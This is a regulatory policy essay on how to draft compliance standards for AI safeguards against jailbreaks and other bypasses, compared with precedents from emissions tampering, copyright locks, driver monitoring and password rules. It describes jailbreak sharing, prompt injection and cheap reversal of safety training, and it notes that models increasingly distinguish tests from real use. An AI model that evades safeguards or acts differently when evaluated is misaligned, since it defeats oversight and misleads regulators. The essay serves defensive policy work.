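# Writing compliance standards for AI safeguards that users keep learning to defeat

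## AI safeguards, the people who get round them, and the kinds of rule available

AI safeguards are the technical and organisational measures that keep an AI system from giving users certain outputs or uses, such as instructions for a chemical weapon or fake intimate images of a real person. Most developers' risk management is still voluntary, but a few jurisdictions have started to turn some of these practices into legal duties. Such duties require a written definition of an adequate safeguard and someone to judge whether a given developer has one.

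Both jobs are harder than they would be for a fire door, because people work to defeat AI safeguards and learn from each attempt. A *bypass* is any way of obtaining what a safeguard should withhold. A *jailbreak* is a bypass that works through what the user sends to an AI model, without changing the model, and a *universal jailbreak* is one technique that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. An *adversarial user* tries to defeat a safeguard and switches methods when the safeguard holds. Lawmakers have already written rules for such people among car owners, hackers and banned social media users, and those rules are the closest thing to evidence about what might work for AI.

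### What the safeguards are

Some safeguards are built into the model. Developers train it to refuse certain requests, using examples of good refusals and people's ratings of its answers. In adversarial training, they attack the model and train it to withstand those attacks. Some developers also remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model can reveal less of it.

Classifiers are programs outside the model that check a user's message before the model answers it, or the answer before the user gets it, and block what they identify as forbidden. *Beyond Training* (2026), which catalogues the controls that AI providers apply while their models are running, lists such classifiers on Anthropic's servers.

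Monitoring follows a user's behaviour over time. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview from the period of OpenAI's GPT-4, describes the usual responses to a user whose requests a filter keeps blocking: a warning, a temporary cut in access, or a ban. In the grouping used by the *Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, access controls determine who may use a model and which of its capabilities they can reach. They include account registration, identity checks and age checks. A company other than the model's developer may run these checks. According to *Beyond Training*, OpenAI advises businesses that build on its models to verify their customers, but the platform does not enforce this.

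*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026 by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, adds evaluations before release to the list. Evaluations inform the decision to release a model and the design of its other safeguards, but they do not stop anyone by themselves. A rule that sets a measured limit cannot work without them.

Each of these measures lets some misuse through, so developers use several together, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Each also produces some *false refusals*, in which a safeguard blocks a legitimate request.

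### Why a repair seldom ends the contest

The people who try to get round safeguards range from curious users to criminals and people working for states. They also include researchers and "red teams", who attack a system to find its weaknesses before anyone else does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, found that criminal groups and state-associated attackers were using general-purpose AI in cyber operations. This finding does not show how often the misuse required bypassing a safeguard, since much harmful work looks innocent and does not trigger one.

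Getting round a safeguard takes less skill than one might expect, because users share techniques. In the GPT-4 period, as Clifford noted, users collected working jailbreaks on public websites, so a beginner could copy what an expert had found. Users jailbroke GPT-4 within 24 hours of its release, although OpenAI had spent six months on safety measures.

Safeguards have improved since then. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence runs to December 2025, report that many leading models now resist most of the older techniques, and that the success rate of attacks has been falling but remains relatively high. Their chart of this trend plots developers' own figures for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI system reads, so it is better evidence about that problem than about users' jailbreaks. On jailbreaks, they cite a crowd-sourcing project that gathered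 over 60,000 successful attacks on state-of-the-art models.

The contest between developers and attackers continues mainly because developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train a model against it. The attacker therefore moves first, and the repair covers what the attacker has already shown. Bengio and colleagues call the result a game of "cat and mouse". Developers could try to get ahead by blocking more broadly, but this increases false refusals. Monitoring has a similar problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that as models and users change together, the signals that once identified suspicious users become outdated.

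Developers may be unable to repair safeguards in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because they cannot recall the copies or make anyone install an update. Clifford cited a study that reversed the safety training of several of Meta's Llama models for under $200.

Repairs are still useful, because blocking a published technique stops everyone who relied on copying it, and the next technique may take longer to find. But a standard that treats a safeguard as finished once it passes inspection will soon be out of date, because the safeguard will have changed since the inspection.

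### Two failures that need different remedies

When a chatbot gives out something it should have withheld, a user may have found a way past a sound safeguard, or the safeguard may always have been weak and the developer made it look strong.

Emissions law has had to deal with evasion by both vehicle owners and manufacturers. Owners remove the pollution controls from their vehicles, and Volkswagen evaded the US limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years.

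For AI, the second failure need not involve fraud, or even intent. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), an exploratory case study, warns of replies that combine the language of refusal with substantive operational help. A developer who counts refusals could score such a reply as a success. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, according to Bengio and colleagues, so a good result in testing may not carry over to public use. Sometimes a developer discloses too little for outsiders to judge its safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the developer xAI 19% for its deployment measures because xAI's framework named safety training, system prompts and filters, but gave little detail and did not tie them to a specific threshold. This low mark for disclosure doesn't prove that the safeguards were weak.

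The remedies for users who defeat safeguards can conflict with the remedies for developers who make misleading claims about them. Countering users depends on finding and fixing bypasses quickly, which is easier if developers report them freely. Misleading claims call for independent tests and penalties. A drafter who thinks only about misleading claims may punish every reported bypass, and developers will then learn to report fewer of them.

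### Four forms of rule

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has studied for more than two decades how the form of a rule affects what firms do. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sorted rules by whether they intervene when a firm plans, when it acts, or when its output reaches the world.

A *prescriptive rule* governs what the firm does when it acts, by naming the measure it must install or the step it must take. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, suggest a rule that a chatbot must respond with information about a crisis hotline if a user asks for instructions for self-harm. An inspector can easily check whether a firm has complied with such a rule. Prescriptive rules suit an industry whose firms are similar and whose technology changes little. Elsewhere, they can keep firms using an old method and remove the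 incentive to look for a better one.

A *performance standard* applies to the output, specifying a result and leaving the means open. The standard can be loose or tight. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash, 2003) gives the example of vegetation beside a railway line. A loose standard requires that it not become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility, while a tight one requires that it stay at least three feet from the track. In both cases the regulator must be able to measure the result it sets.

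Coglianese's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017) describes two ways such standards can fail. Firms may aim at the test and miss its purpose, and regulators may measure one benefit and lose another. When the United States required child-resistant medicine containers, manufacturers met the standard with containers that adults struggled to open, and some adults then left them open. Similarly, a chatbot that refused nearly everything would satisfy any limit on bypasses, but its users might well leave for a product with weaker safeguards.

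A *management-based rule* intervenes at the planning stage, requiring the firm to assess its own risks, plan against them and keep the plan current. American meat and poultry processors have worked under one since the 1990s. Each must identify the hazards at every stage of processing, choose the points at which it can control them, set a limit for each point, monitor it, and write down what it will do when something exceeds the limit. Inspectors may examine the plan and the records, but the firm does not need advance approval. A rule's effect depends heavily on its drafting. Coglianese and Lazer describe a Massachusetts law that required heavy users of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less, but did not require them to follow the plans.

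A *duty of care* is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions, and courts or regulators decide case by case what those are. The closest match in this scholarship is the fourth type of rule in the National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter in a 2018 study of high-hazard industries. This type requires a firm to avoid the ultimate harm and lets the firm decide how. It includes tort liability and general duties, such as the duty of American employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards. The match is imperfect because an operator can be liable for an oil spill however careful it was, whereas it breaches a duty of care only by failing to take reasonable precautions.

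Coglianese and Lazer would choose the form of rule for AI safeguards by asking how much it costs the regulator to measure the output, and how similar the regulated firms are, both to each other and over time. They find the case for management-based rules strongest where measurement is expensive and the firms differ. Coglianese and Crum say both conditions hold for AI.

The argument seems to apply only partly to safeguards. Coglianese and Crum rely heavily on the variety of AI's uses, and a rule about a short list of forbidden uses faces much less variety. Change over time is still a problem, because adversarial users more or less guarantee it. So is measurement, because the number of attempts that succeed depends on who is attacking and how hard they try. The track record is also less reassuring than it looks, because the successes that Coglianese and Crum cite are reductions in toxic air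 pollution and foodborne illness, and neither hazard involves an opponent who studies the firm's defences. They do accept that a regulator can combine the forms, with prescriptive rules for the few problems that everyone understands.

A *ratchet* tightens a standard on a schedule or when a stated event occurs. It determines when a firm's obligations increase, so a drafter can attach one to any of the four forms, which determine what those obligations are. Coglianese and Crum come close to proposing a ratchet when they argue that known failures may justify more frequent monitoring, greater disclosure of test results, or a requirement that the regulator approve the firm's plan.

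### One requirement written four ways

Suppose a legislature wants public chatbots to withhold help with making chemical weapons. The drafts below use invented numbers.

| Form | Requirement | A ratchet for it |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive rule | The provider shall run a classifier on every message and every reply, and shall block whatever the classifier flags as help with making a chemical weapon. | Each January the regulator publishes a longer or stricter list of required measures. |
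| Performance standard | In the regulator's test, no more than 1 attempt in 1,000 shall obtain help with making a chemical weapon. | After two years the limit falls to 1 in 2,000. |
| Management-based rule | The provider shall identify how users might obtain help with making a chemical weapon, adopt and test measures against each route, and review the plan every six months. | After a confirmed bypass, the provider shall review the plan monthly and submit it for approval. |
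| Duty of care | The provider shall take reasonable precautions against its chatbot helping anyone to make a chemical weapon. | Once most large providers have adopted a measure, the law presumes that a provider without it has been careless. |

If a new jailbreak spreads the day after the rule takes effect, a provider under the prescriptive rule still complies as long as its classifier is running, even if the classifier flags nothing. Under the performance standard, it complies until the regulator adds the new technique to the test. The management-based rule covers the jailbreak without being redrafted because the provider must review its plan every six months, though that is a long wait if no ratchet shortens the interval. Under the duty of care, nobody can be sure whether the provider complies until a court or regulator decides what a careful provider would have done. Each successive rule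 in the table gives the provider less certainty but covers more of the attacks that its drafters did not foresee.

A developer can exploit each draft in a different way to make a weak safeguard look strong. It can install a poor classifier, tune the chatbot to the test, or write an impressive plan and ignore it. The duty of care is harder to satisfy on paper, but a developer who breaches it may be caught only after someone has been harmed.

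### Five questions for each precedent

Laws on emissions, cybersecurity and content moderation have used all of these kinds of rule, against different opponents and with different results. Their records can be compared by asking the same five questions about each.

1. Whom does the rule treat as the adversary? A rule written against dishonest manufacturers may do nothing about determined users, and the reverse is just as likely.
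2. Who learns of a bypass first? It may be the firm, the regulator, an outside researcher or the people using it, and a rule that relies on the firm's reports needs to give the firm a reason to make them.
3. How fast can the rule respond? The relevant clock starts when a bypass begins to spread. A firm may be able to repair a safeguard long before a legislature can amend a statute.
4. Who bears the cost? Some of it falls on firms as engineering and testing, and some falls on honest users through false refusals, identity checks and lost privacy.
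5. Did evasion fall? Compliance figures cannot settle this, because a firm can obey a rule to the letter while its users go on evading the safeguard. An answer needs a measure of evasion from before the rule as well as after it, and some check that the evaders did not simply move somewhere the rule does not reach, as users of a well-guarded chatbot can move to an open-weight model.

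## Deciding whom the rule binds: what emissions law learned from owners who remove their controls

A rule about bypasses can place duties on the company that makes the safeguard, the user who bypasses it, whoever sells the means to do so, or all three. American emissions law has tried each approach. Vehicle owners have reason to evade the law because pollution controls cost money to maintain and removing them can add power or save fuel.

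### Two bans

An owner or workshop that removes or disables a required emissions control after sale is *tampering*. The Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, forbids "any person" to do this knowingly. It separately forbids making, selling, offering or installing a part if "a principal effect" of the part is to bypass or disable a control. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calls such parts *aftermarket defeat devices*, to distinguish them from the defeat devices that some manufacturers have built into new cars.

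The ban on parts is easier to enforce than the ban on tampering, because a tamperer must have acted knowingly, while a seller is liable if they *should* have known what the part was for. A seller also cannot escape liability by pointing to another benefit, such as extra horsepower, because defeating the control need only be one of the part's principal effects.

Before 1990, the U.S. Code's tampering ban applied after sale only to manufacturers, dealers, repair and leasing businesses, and fleet operators, not to private owners. Congress extended it to everyone that year and added the ban on parts, according to the amendment notes to the U.S. Code's *Emission Standards for Moving Sources*. EPA has since rarely used its power over individual owners. It has concentrated on manufacturers and suppliers of the parts and encouraged the states, many of which have their own tampering laws, to deal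 with demand.

### Counting the evaders

State officials often asked EPA how common tampering was, but for years it had no figures. EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) gave a partial answer, based on about five years of investigations. It covers only heavier diesel pickups (8,500 to 14,000 pounds) and only "full deletes", in which someone removes or disables all the control hardware.

EPA's engineers counted sales of the software that a full delete almost always requires. Its makers generally lock each copy to a single vehicle, so each sale should correspond to one truck. EPA had the makers' sales figures for 18 product lines and distributors' figures for another 27. Distributors account for only part of a product's sales, so EPA scaled up their figures, assuming they captured 25, 50 or 75 percent of the total, depending on how many other shops offered the product.

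The records alone accounted for 352,109 trucks, and scaling up raised the number to 557,478. More than a third of the widely quoted figure of 550,000 therefore rests on EPA's assumption about distributors. About 3.8 million diesel pickups of this class from model year 2003 or later, the ones likely to have had such controls when new, were registered in 2016, so the two counts are 9 and 15 percent of that fleet.

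To estimate the excess pollution, EPA multiplied the number of trucks by the miles each still had to run and by the difference in emissions per mile. In its tests, trucks without controls emitted 30 to 300 times as much nitrogen oxide as trucks with them. EPA calculated that the tampered trucks would emit an extra 570,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 5,000 tons of particulate matter over their remaining lives. The extra nitrogen oxides alone equal the output of more than 9 million additional compliant pickups, over twice as many as were on the road. A standard that measured only the share of people evading it would have missed most of this pollution, since a modest minority emitted more than the whole compliant fleet.

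EPA warned that the study was not an estimate of how common tampering is. It left out 12 product lines for which EPA had no sales data, along with every partial removal and every other kind of vehicle. Other errors inflate its figures, since the percentages divide a decade of tampering by one year's registrations and some buyers may never have installed what they bought. The omissions probably outweigh these errors, but outsiders cannot check because EPA withheld the underlying records, some of which belonged to open cases.

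### Going after the sellers

EPA made aftermarket defeat devices a national enforcement priority from fiscal year 2020 through 2023. According to EPA's *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative*, the agency finished 172 civil cases in those years, with $55.5 million in penalties, and 17 criminal cases, with $5.6 million in penalties and a total of 54 months of incarceration. It also trained inspectors from 26 states.

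These penalties were small compared with the trade they were meant to stop. Aaron Rudolf and his company, Rudy's Performance Parts, sold or installed over 250,000 devices between 2014 and 2019. EPA announced a $7 million civil penalty, and the criminal fines added $3 million. Together they amounted to at most $40 per device, when the legal maximum in 2020 was $4,819. *Trump issues Clean Air Act pardons for diesel mechanics* (Guillén, 2026) describes other cases, including that of Jonathan Achtemeier. His company made $5 million in gross profits from removing pollution control software, according to prosecutors, and he received a $25,000 fine and four months in prison. The prison term was probably the part of the sentence that a seller could not treat as a business expense.

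EPA had less success with the marketplaces where sellers advertise. The government sued eBay in 2023 over listings for defeat devices, but a federal judge dismissed the case the next year, partly because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields websites from liability for what their users post. A U.S. ban on selling jailbreaks would face the same obstacle if it were applied to the sites that host them.

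### The federal retreat

In January 2026 the Justice Department told prosecutors to stop bringing criminal charges over these devices and to drop pending cases. CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating* traces the decision to an argument by defence lawyers. Prosecutors had relied on a provision against tampering with monitoring equipment that the Act requires vehicle owners or others to maintain. The defence argued that a vehicle's onboard diagnostic system is not such equipment, so tampering with it is only a civil offence. EPA's career lawyers disagreed in an internal memo, but the agency's new head of enforcement ended its criminal investigations too.

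The bans themselves did not change. National Law Review's *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering* (2026) noted that the Justice Department had promised to continue civil enforcement, that many states were stepping up their own, and that a later administration could still prosecute violations within the five-year limitation period. The retreat went further for those already convicted. In March, according to Rudy's law firm, Sidley (2026), a court released Rudy's from probation and its unpaid criminal fines. In July President Trump pardoned nine people, including Rudolf, and described their crimes as "fixing their car".

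It is less clear how far civil enforcement against tampering has fallen, because the available counts cover all pollution law. *Making America Polluted Again* (Sellers, Barrett and colleagues, 2026) found that EPA began eight civil court cases between late January and the end of November 2025, a third of the number in the same period of 2024. *Declining Environmental Enforcement in Trump's Second Term* (Environmental Integrity Project, 2026) used court records and counted 16 cases over a full year, 76 percent fewer than in President Biden's first year. Some of the loss of attention to tampering predates 2025, because the national campaign ended on schedule in 2023.

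Many of those convicted said they were helping people who could not afford repairs. This explains some of the tampering, but EPA's study found that about half of it happened by the time a truck was three years old, which is early for parts to have worn out. The defence was still politically effective because mechanics make sympathetic defendants. A teenager prosecuted for getting past a chatbot's safeguards with a clever prompt would attract even more sympathy.

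### Making the product harder to alter

Regulators can also require manufacturers to build vehicles that resist tampering. EPA does this indirectly through its rules on *adjustable parameters*, which are settings that affect emissions and that someone could change after the engine leaves the factory. EPA may test the engine at any setting an owner could practically reach, and the engine must pass at all of them. The manufacturer can make the engine clean across that whole range, or put the dirty settings out of reach with seals, stops or locked software. Whether an owner could practically reach a mechanical setting depends on factors such as how long the change takes and how much the tools cost.

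This definition of resistance is sensible because it does not require tampering to be impossible. But versions of these rules already applied to the pickups in EPA's study. The rules govern what an owner can adjust, and a determined industry supplied owners with the means to change more than that.

A second kind of design makes tampering or neglect unpleasant. Many diesel trucks need a fluid that helps the exhaust system break down nitrogen oxides. If the tank runs dry or the system detects a fault, the engine cuts its power, which the industry calls a derate. A derate penalizes careless owners without an inspection, but a faulty sensor can also slow an honest driver to a crawl on a highway, giving that driver a reason to have the whole system removed.

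In July 2026, EPA proposed abolishing derates, a change it expects to save truckers $12 billion (Guthrie, 2026, *EPA unveils proposal to save truckers $12B, eliminate DEF deratements entirely*). Opponents expect more tampering. In NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), eight environmental groups calculate that if 2 percent of heavy trucks ran without diesel exhaust fluid, heavy trucks' nitrogen oxide emissions between 2027 and 2055 could rise by as much as 38 percent. The 2 percent is an assumption, and neither side seems to have measured how many owners derates deter from tampering and how many they provoke into it.

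The European Union's Euro 7 regulation, adopted in 2024, puts the duty on manufacturers more directly. They must design vehicles to minimise weaknesses that could lead to tampering with the engine, the pollution controls, the odometer and other systems. They are expected to prevent exploitation as far as possible given the best knowledge at the time of approval. If a weakness emerges later, they must remove it, by a software update or some other means. The regulation's starting date for new types of cars and vans is 29 November 2026, so it has no record yet. On paper it is better suited than the American rules to dealing with people who keep finding new ways to tamper, because the manufacturer's duty continues after the vehicle has passed its test.

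### The five questions, for owner tampering

1. The Clean Air Act treats owners, workshops and sellers all as adversaries. EPA in practice treated sellers as the adversary, and owners as customers who would have less to buy if the sellers went out of business.

2. Sellers and owners learn of a bypass first, and neither has any reason to report it. EPA relied on inspections, test purchases, tips and demands for sales records. Some of the products also stop the vehicle from warning that its controls are missing.

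3. Enforcement took years. EPA warned one seller, Matt Geouge, in 2015, and a court sentenced him in 2022, by which time he had sold over 14,000 devices. Rudolf's sentence came five years after the last of the sales in his case.

4. Owners pay for maintenance and for breakdowns. Honest parts makers bear a cost too, since EPA's *Tampering Pollutes Our Air*, a pamphlet for the trade, tells sellers to hold proof, such as test results, that a part will not increase emissions. When the controls come off, everyone who breathes the exhaust pays.

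5. Nobody knows whether evasion fell. DieselNet's *US EPA confirms widespread emission tampering in diesel pickups* (2020) called EPA's study apparently the first attempt anywhere to quantify tampering, so there was no earlier baseline. The study's data stop at the end of 2019, just as the national campaign was getting under way, and EPA's account of the results counts cases and penalties. Some sellers certainly stopped, but their customers may have gone elsewhere.

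### Copyright law's exemptions

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which protects the technical locks on films, music and software, has a similar pair of bans. One provision forbids circumventing a lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, and others forbid making or supplying tools designed mainly for circumvention. Unlike the Clean Air Act, it requires little of whoever installed the lock. In 2000 a federal court held that the encryption on DVDs counted as an "effective" measure, even though a teenager had helped to break it. Such a law can punish people for defeating a weak safeguard without giving anyone a reason to strengthen it.

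The Act also has a periodic exemption process, which emissions law lacks. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the Copyright Office, can exempt particular uses from the ban on circumvention. Good-faith security research has had such an exemption since 2015, but researchers must ask for renewal each time. The exemption does not extend to the ban on tools, so a researcher may be allowed to break a lock but not to give a colleague the tools to do it.

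EPA opposed a related exemption in 2015, for owners who wanted to repair or modify vehicle software, because it feared more tampering. Two months later regulators exposed Volkswagen's cheating, which was hidden in the kind of software the exemptions would open to outsiders. The Librarian granted exemptions for both repair and research but delayed most of the new permissions by a year. A ban on bypasses could stop people from discovering that a control never worked, because finding that out may require the same steps as defeating it.

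AI researchers asked for such an exemption in 2024 so they could test generative AI systems for bias and other failings. The Copyright Office accepted that the research mattered but advised against the exemption, because it found that the obstacles researchers described, such as suspended accounts and restrictive terms of service, did not come from section 1201. An AI law that only exempted researchers from its own ban would leave those obstacles in place. Researchers would need a *safe harbour*, a provision that shields people from liability if they follow stated measures, and it would have to limit what both developers and prosecutors can do to them.

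### Whom to bind for AI

Emissions law could reasonably target sellers because there were few of them and they kept invoices. EPA's study identified 32 makers of the relevant software. A jailbreak, however, may be a sentence that anyone can copy for free. Because the same sentence can appear in a criminal's notes, a newspaper and a research paper, a court would have difficulty identifying its "principal effect". A ban on publishing it would also conflict with free speech law in many countries. A narrower ban, on selling bypasses or access to them while knowing what the buyers want, would avoid most of these problems. It might reduce sales, but it would do little to stop people from sharing bypasses for free.

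Binding users looks weaker still. EPA rarely pursued individual truck owners, even though every truck has a registration plate. Many chatbot users are anonymous, and identifying them all to punish a few would take away everyone else's privacy. A general ban on jailbreaking would also tend to catch researchers first, because they publish under their own names. It seems better to punish what a user does with the output, such as making a weapon or distributing a fake intimate image, and to leave the attempt itself to the developer, who can suspend the account and, unlike EPA, has logs that show the attempt.

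That leaves the developer with most of the duty. Following Euro 7, the closest precedent, the developer should build the safeguard to resist known bypasses and repair it when someone finds another. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can update it for every user at once, which carmakers can seldom do and developers of open-weight models cannot. The adjustable-parameter rules suggest how to deal with businesses that build products on someone else's model. If such a business can change a setting that weakens a safeguard, the developer should have to show that the safeguard holds at every available setting, or lock the setting. The business, like a fleet operator, is also easy to identify and could have its own duty not to remove the developer's safeguards.

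Duties on developers may also be harder to undo than a campaign against evaders. A single memo ended the criminal tampering cases, but EPA's plan to drop derates has had to go through public comment and was still not final in mid-November (Clark, 2026, *What fleets need to know about EPA’s proposed 2027 NOx rule changes*). A government can also decline to enforce a duty on developers, but the safeguards they have already built would keep working.

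## Naming the safeguard in the rule

A rule that binds developers still has to state what they must do. A prescriptive rule does this most directly, by naming the required measure, but adversarial users can then learn from the rule what they have to defeat. Carmakers, computer system operators and Chinese chatbot providers have all worked under such rules.

### A sensor for hands

Many new cars can steer and keep their distance from other traffic, but a driver must supervise them and be ready to take over. Driver monitoring is the safeguard meant to stop people from using such a car as if it drove itself.

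UN Regulation 79, an international rule on steering equipment, specifies how a lane-keeping system must monitor the driver. In the version that the Australian Government (2018) reproduced in its national vehicle standards, the system must be able to detect that the driver is holding the wheel. Within 15 seconds of the driver letting go, it must display a picture showing that the driver should take hold. Within 30 seconds, it must turn the picture red and sound a warning. It must then switch itself off within another 30 seconds, so a driver can let go for up to a minute before the system shuts off.

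A tester can check this with little more than a stopwatch. But the lane-keeping provisions only require the manufacturer to explain to the testing body how the detector works, not to make it hard to fool. The same regulation requires remote-controlled parking systems to have protection against unauthorised operation, so the drafters had considered misuse elsewhere.

Some drivers fooled such sensors with a device sold for that purpose. The United States does not apply the UN regulations, but Teslas there also checked for hands on the wheel. In June 2018 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, sent a cease-and-desist letter to the seller of the Autopilot Buddy, a device for silencing the warnings of Tesla's Autopilot system. According to NHTSA's *CONSUMER ADVISORY* (2018), the company had marketed it as a "nag reduction device", and the agency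 gave the company ten days to certify that American sales had ended. NHTSA could act because it regulates aftermarket devices as vehicle equipment. Like EPA's cases against sellers of emissions defeat devices, the letter did not address the annoyance that had created the market.

That annoyance was considerable. In a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), 14 people drove more than 19,300 kilometres with Autopilot and triggered 3,858 attention warnings (Malay Mail, 2024), or about one every five kilometres. The drivers responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the wheel.

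IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) noted that some people did other things at the wheel while meeting the system's attention requirements. Fourteen drivers are too few to show how common this is, but a sturdier sensor would not solve the problem. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith pointed out in Fortune (2022) that someone can easily have a hand on the wheel and pay no attention to the road. The rule named a *proxy*, something easy to detect that usually accompanies what the drafter wants, and drivers learned to supply the proxy without paying attention.

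### The Autopilot recall

American law had no equivalent of Regulation 79, so NHTSA relied on its general power to pursue safety defects. Fortune quoted its investigators' view that misuse by a driver does not necessarily rule out a defect in the car.

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) reviews 956 crashes. The agency set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was otherwise unrelated. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. At least 13 fatal crashes apparently involved foreseeable misuse. The agency concluded that Tesla had paired a "weak driver engagement system" with a system that invited drivers to trust it. These cars would have complied with a rule that required only a check for hands on the wheel.

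Tesla recalled about two million vehicles in December 2023 and changed their software. It enlarged the warnings on some models, monitored drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on and near traffic controls off the highway, and introduced a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. It also offered a new way to activate Autopilot that made it more obvious when the steering had disengaged.

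Four months later, NHTSA closed its investigation and, the same day, opened another into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in cars that already had the new software. That count reveals little without the distance driven, which the agency asked Tesla to supply. The agency also raised more telling concerns, including that the new activation method was optional on cars already sold and that drivers could switch it off again. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) adds that Tesla had since altered the sensitivity of the closer monitoring. In preliminary tests with the cabin camera's view obscured, the agency found no difference in when warnings began under the old and new software.

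By January 2026 Tesla had installed the remedy in 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is an excellent completion rate, almost 99 percent, but it doesn't measure whether drivers pay attention. In September 2026 a member of Congress cited an NBC News count of 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year (Claims Journal, *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers*, 2026). The videos show that the problem survived the recall, though they can't establish how often it happens, and the complaint also covered Tesla's more capable Full Self-Driving system.

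### Adding the eyes, and a duty about misuse

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which governs more capable assistance systems, requires cars to monitor the driver's eyes as well as hands. The car must warn a driver who has let go for five seconds, or ten if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road. It must also warn a driver who has looked away for five seconds, and intensify that warning within three more. If the driver still does not respond, the car must begin a safe stop. If this happens more than once, the car must disable the system for the rest of the trip.

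These are still named measures, and Regulation 171 acknowledges that current monitoring cannot directly detect a driver whose mind has wandered. But it also requires the manufacturer to take "effective measures to guard against reasonably foreseeable misuse by the driver" and against unauthorised modification. This requirement matters more than the second sensor because it lets an approval authority ask what the manufacturer has done about a well-known bypass, whereas under the lane-keeping provisions of Regulation 79 the manufacturer could point to a working detector.

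The UN body has revised the new regulation quickly. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2025) records a first set of amendments that added requirements for hands-free driving, and a second set went forward for a vote in June 2026. At a January 2026 meeting described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question. The chair of the drafting group replied that each revision had added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies. The regulation has therefore kept up with what manufacturers want to sell, but it is unknown whether it has kept up with how drivers behave.

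In the United States, carmakers chose their own safeguards. IIHS rated those on 14 systems in March 2024 and found one adequate, two marginal and 11 poor (Fortune, 2024). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but cannot make rules. After two fatal crashes involving Ford's hands-free BlueCruise system, it criticised both the limits of driver monitoring and the lack of federal guidelines (NTSB (2026) is its full report). It asked NHTSA to require monitoring that can minimise disengagement and misuse, and listed functions that the monitoring must have "at a minimum", such as warning drivers when many short glances away from the road add up. Like Regulation 171, this proposal combines named measures with a broader aim, so carmakers would have to install the measures and also meet the aim.

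### Passwords that expire

Compulsory password changes rested on simple arithmetic. The US Defense Department's *Password Management Guideline* (1985) calculated the chance that an attacker guesses a password during its lifetime as

P = L × R / S

where L is the password's lifetime, R is the number of guesses the attacker can make per day, and S is the number of possible passwords. Halving the lifetime halves the chance. The guideline set a maximum of one year. It also recommended that machines generate the passwords, and the formula depends on this, because it treats every possible password as equally likely.

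Many organisations made passwords expire but let people choose their own. The payment card industry's security standard required a new password every 90 days. An auditor could confirm compliance by looking at one setting, which probably helped the practice spread.

Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, studied how users chose new passwords at a university that made them change passwords every three months. The researchers had scrambled password histories from closed accounts, and could recover an earlier password for over 7,700 of them. Users had made such small, predictable changes that, for 17 percent of these accounts, knowing an earlier password let the researchers guess the next in fewer than five attempts. An attacker who also had a stolen file of scrambled passwords could recover 41 percent of the later ones within about three seconds each.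 The sample leans towards weak passwords, since the researchers had to crack one of an account's passwords to include it, but weak passwords most need protection.

Expiry achieves less than the formula suggests even if users behave perfectly, because an attacker who fails to guess one password can keep guessing after it changes. Chiasson and van Oorschot (2015) considered an attacker with time to try each of S possible passwords once. If the password never changes, the attacker is certain to succeed. If the user picks a new random password after every guess, the chance that all S guesses miss is (1 − 1/S)^S, or about 37 percent for any large S, so the attacker still succeeds about 63 percent of the time. No real user would tolerate changing passwords that often.

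In 2017 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose guidelines apply to US federal agencies and influence many other organisations, advised against periodic password changes. It prohibited them in 2025, fifteen years after the university study. The payment card standard still offers changing the password every 90 days as one way to comply for some accounts that rely on a password alone. Once other rule-makers have copied a measure, the body that first promoted it cannot withdraw it everywhere.

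NIST's replacement is also prescriptive. Systems must force a password change when there is evidence of compromise, and must reject new passwords that appear on a list of common or compromised ones. The first requirement replaces scheduled password changes. The second improves as people add to the list, without any change to the rule's wording.

### A ban on one bad default

Britain's ban on universal default passwords deals with the same technology and is likely to last longer. Manufacturers used to ship thousands of identical cameras and routers with the same login. In 2016 the Mirai malware used a list of about sixty such logins to take over hundreds of thousands of devices, and its operators used those devices to knock websites offline.

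Since April 2024, regulations under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 have required each password on a new consumer device to be unique to that device or set by the user. Manufacturers cannot number their passwords in sequence, base them on public information, or make them guessable in any other way that good industry practice would not accept. The maximum penalty is £10 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

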